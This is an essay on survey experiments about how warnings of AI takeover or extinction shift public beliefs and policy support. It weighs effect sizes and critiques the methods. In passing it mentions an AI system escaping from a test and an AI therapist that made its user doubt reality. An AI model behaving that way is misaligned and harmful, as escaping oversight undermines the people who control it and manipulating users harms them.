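The AI Now Institute and other critics argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

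Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep tone and political slant consistent across the groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

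The table compares people who read about existential risks with those who read nothing. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough to produce three or four false positives by chance. The last column shows which results remained statistically significant after they corrected for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
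| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
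| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The headlines made people take existential risk slightly more seriously. The average rose by 0.28 points on the five-point scale, as it would if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one step and the rest didn't move.

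Only one result supports the idea that existential risks distract people from immediate ones. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the expected impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. The third study repeated this measure and found a slight increase, with a margin of error of about ±0.29, so a drop of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. The average of the two studies would be a drop of only about 0.15 points.

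The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes the bolder claim that worries about AI tend to reinforce one another. The first study supports this, because headlines about existential risk also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. But the effect was smaller in the third study and could have been due to chance. The evidence that these worries don't compete is therefore better than the evidence that they reinforce each other.

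These experiments can't show whether takeover stories make people worry less about dependence, because the immediate risks they covered included bias, misinformation and job losses, but not lost skills or replaced relationships. Hoes and Gilardi also studied individual readers, whereas AI Now is concerned with institutions too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that extinction warnings could still affect what regulators and funders pay attention to. Small agencies may have trouble investigating both dangers at once, even if voters can worry about both.

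### Longer warnings

Longer texts seem to have larger effects than a mild warning such as a few headlines. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans for their views before and after they read one of five packets of three articles. Four packets contained neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike terms such as "how they think". The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained unedited extracts about catastrophic risks and major harms to society.

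The Doomsday packet substantially changed the views of the 97 people who read it, while the humanlike wording had little or no effect. An article that describes a model as "thinking" therefore probably doesn't persuade many readers that AI is more than a tool. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure might.

The researchers included the Doomsday packet mainly to check that a single reading session could change views at all. It combined several dangers, so its effect can't be attributed to fear of takeover alone. The researchers also dropped people who failed a reading test, which removed 19% of one group but 3% of the Doomsday readers. Unequal losses like these can make the groups less alike, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

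Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied people who heard the case for fearing an AI takeover in person. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if its development went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

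The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the middle of each, so the 20-point rise is a move of just one range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

The study had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after a lecture on something else. Random changes of mind would go in both directions, so they can't easily explain why nearly five times as many people raised their estimates as lowered them. But some attendees may have given higher estimates because they sensed this was expected. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they found the talk unconvincing. Soares also had a stake in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and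 the study.

People who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical, either. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Newcomers to the subject seemed easiest to persuade. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

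Noah C. Wilson asked people who had read a three-minute article on superintelligence how much it had changed their minds. Of these readers, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably overstate the effect, because people who have just read a warning can guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and those who already supported regulation may say the article made them more supportive. Wilson could have tested the effect better by asking for people's views before and after reading, and comparing them with people who read something else.

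### Which dangers campaigners should talk about

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which works on public communication about AI's risks, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst.

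This method stops people from rating every message highly, but some theme must come last even if all are persuasive. The ranking doesn't show whether any message changed what people believed or which laws they wanted. It also predates the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have made existential risk seem less remote.

Messages about existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children and jobs appealed most to people aged 65 and over with adult children. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which concern misuse, appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. So there is little sign here that any party or generation is especially receptive to warnings about takeover.

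The children and mental health themes overlap with dependence but don't isolate it. The mental health theme did poorly mostly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about average. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly received message can make a whole theme look unpersuasive.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can connect to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. Telling people that a danger is near doesn't seem to be enough to alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told people that job-threatening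 AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given later ones. Perhaps this is because people need to picture how a danger would affect them, and a date doesn't help them do so.

### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial or move a slider up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages their positions moment by moment, so a campaign can find the sentence where ratings fell. Researchers often add a group discussion in which participants can explain their reactions.

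Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious tests messages for paying clients but doesn't name a sponsor for this work. The memo mainly advises on how to argue for AI safety rules, so the sponsor probably supported them.

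In the first round, participants supported six safeguards whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch"
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

People could support most of these policies without expecting a takeover. Someone might want a say over data centers because of electricity bills, or export controls because of China, which worried the conservatives more than the liberals.

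Engagious first tested a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, though they preferred specific safeguards to "more regulation" in general.

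Engagious also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which hadn't worked well because AI users didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though many participants worried about its effects on children's education and development. The replacement, "AI is dehumanizing," did much better, slightly more so among liberals than conservatives. This fits other surveys in which people worried more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. "Dehumanizing" isn't a criticism of the listener, but it is also vaguer. It could describe a friendship with a chatbot, a machine that rejects job applicants or an artist losing work, so its success doesn't show that people care more about relationships than about skills.

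Moral language was also popular when Toscano and Stone asked voters about five public figures' statements on AI without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", while 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. These results measure agreement rather than persuasion, and many of the voters probably already held the same opinion.

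Engagious's tests can't show how large an effect any message had, partly because the groups were small. Engagious doesn't give their sizes, but if each had 10 people, chance alone could produce a gap of about 31 points between the 20 liberals and 20 conservatives in one round, and of about 22 points between the first and second rounds. Participants in a group discussion also influence one another, so their opinions aren't independent.

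Engagious also didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and the second script left out the AI executives, described the break-in, replaced "dumber" with "dehumanizing" and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made it more persuasive. A proper test would give one random group the executives' warnings and another the break-in, and keep everything else the same.

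Engagious also tested a script that opposed regulation. Participants doubted many of its claims about health, food and the economy, but Engagious itself said the script contained many weak arguments. Better arguments might have been more convincing, as those in the University of Maryland's survey were.

### Changing beliefs and changing policy choices

Small changes in belief may have little effect on policy support. Bullock and colleagues found that people who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about 1 point higher on support for bans, on seven-point scales. Suppose this relationship were entirely causal, and that Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised all of perceived risk as much as they raised belief in AI's capability to cause existential risks. Converting their 0.28 from a five-point to a seven-point scale gives

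increase in perceived risk: 0.28 × 6 / 4 = 0.42

increase in support for bans: 0.42 / 1.6 ≈ 0.26

Average support for bans would rise from 4.71 to about 4.97. The true effect is probably smaller, because only one of the four statements in Bullock and colleagues' risk measure was about extinction, and because some of the link between fear and support must have other causes.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article gives no results for either. In the Harvard study, the closest thing to a policy question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Most of the audience already agreed strongly at the start, which left little room for an increase, and they could agree without favoring any particular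 law.

Many safety policies are also already so popular that no message could add much support. Engagious found that people backed safeguards without fearing a catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners don't need to spread fear of takeover to win approval for popular rules. Fear might still make people care more about those rules, or accept a costly measure such as a pause.

Messages about AI can also affect which party people support. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 political and influencer-style videos. Those with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One of them warned that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promised anyone who lost their job a new one, paid for by corporations and billionaires. It also offered voters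 guaranteed incomes, health care and housing, so its appeal doesn't show that fear alone wins votes. The video was about jobs, not takeover or dependence. If Democrats campaign on such messages, they could make AI a more partisan issue.

A message about one danger may lead to policies that also protect against another. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over chatbots linked to suicides could produce mandatory safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protections, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits. An age limit would do nothing about an AI system that escapes from a test, so the outcome would depend on which law campaigners asked for.

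### How long the effects last

Kestin and Soares repeated their questions at the end of the event, and Hou and colleagues asked theirs as soon as people finished reading. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up either. These effects may therefore have faded within days, especially if participants later heard someone dismiss the danger. They may also grow when people hear the same warning repeatedly, as many Americans did in September 2026. To find out, researchers would have to contact the same people again weeks later.

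Experiments testing these messages would also need large groups. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that Cornell's ethics office approved in June 2026, is due to have 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 9 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. If only half the participants remained at a follow-up, chance could produce a gap of about 12 points.
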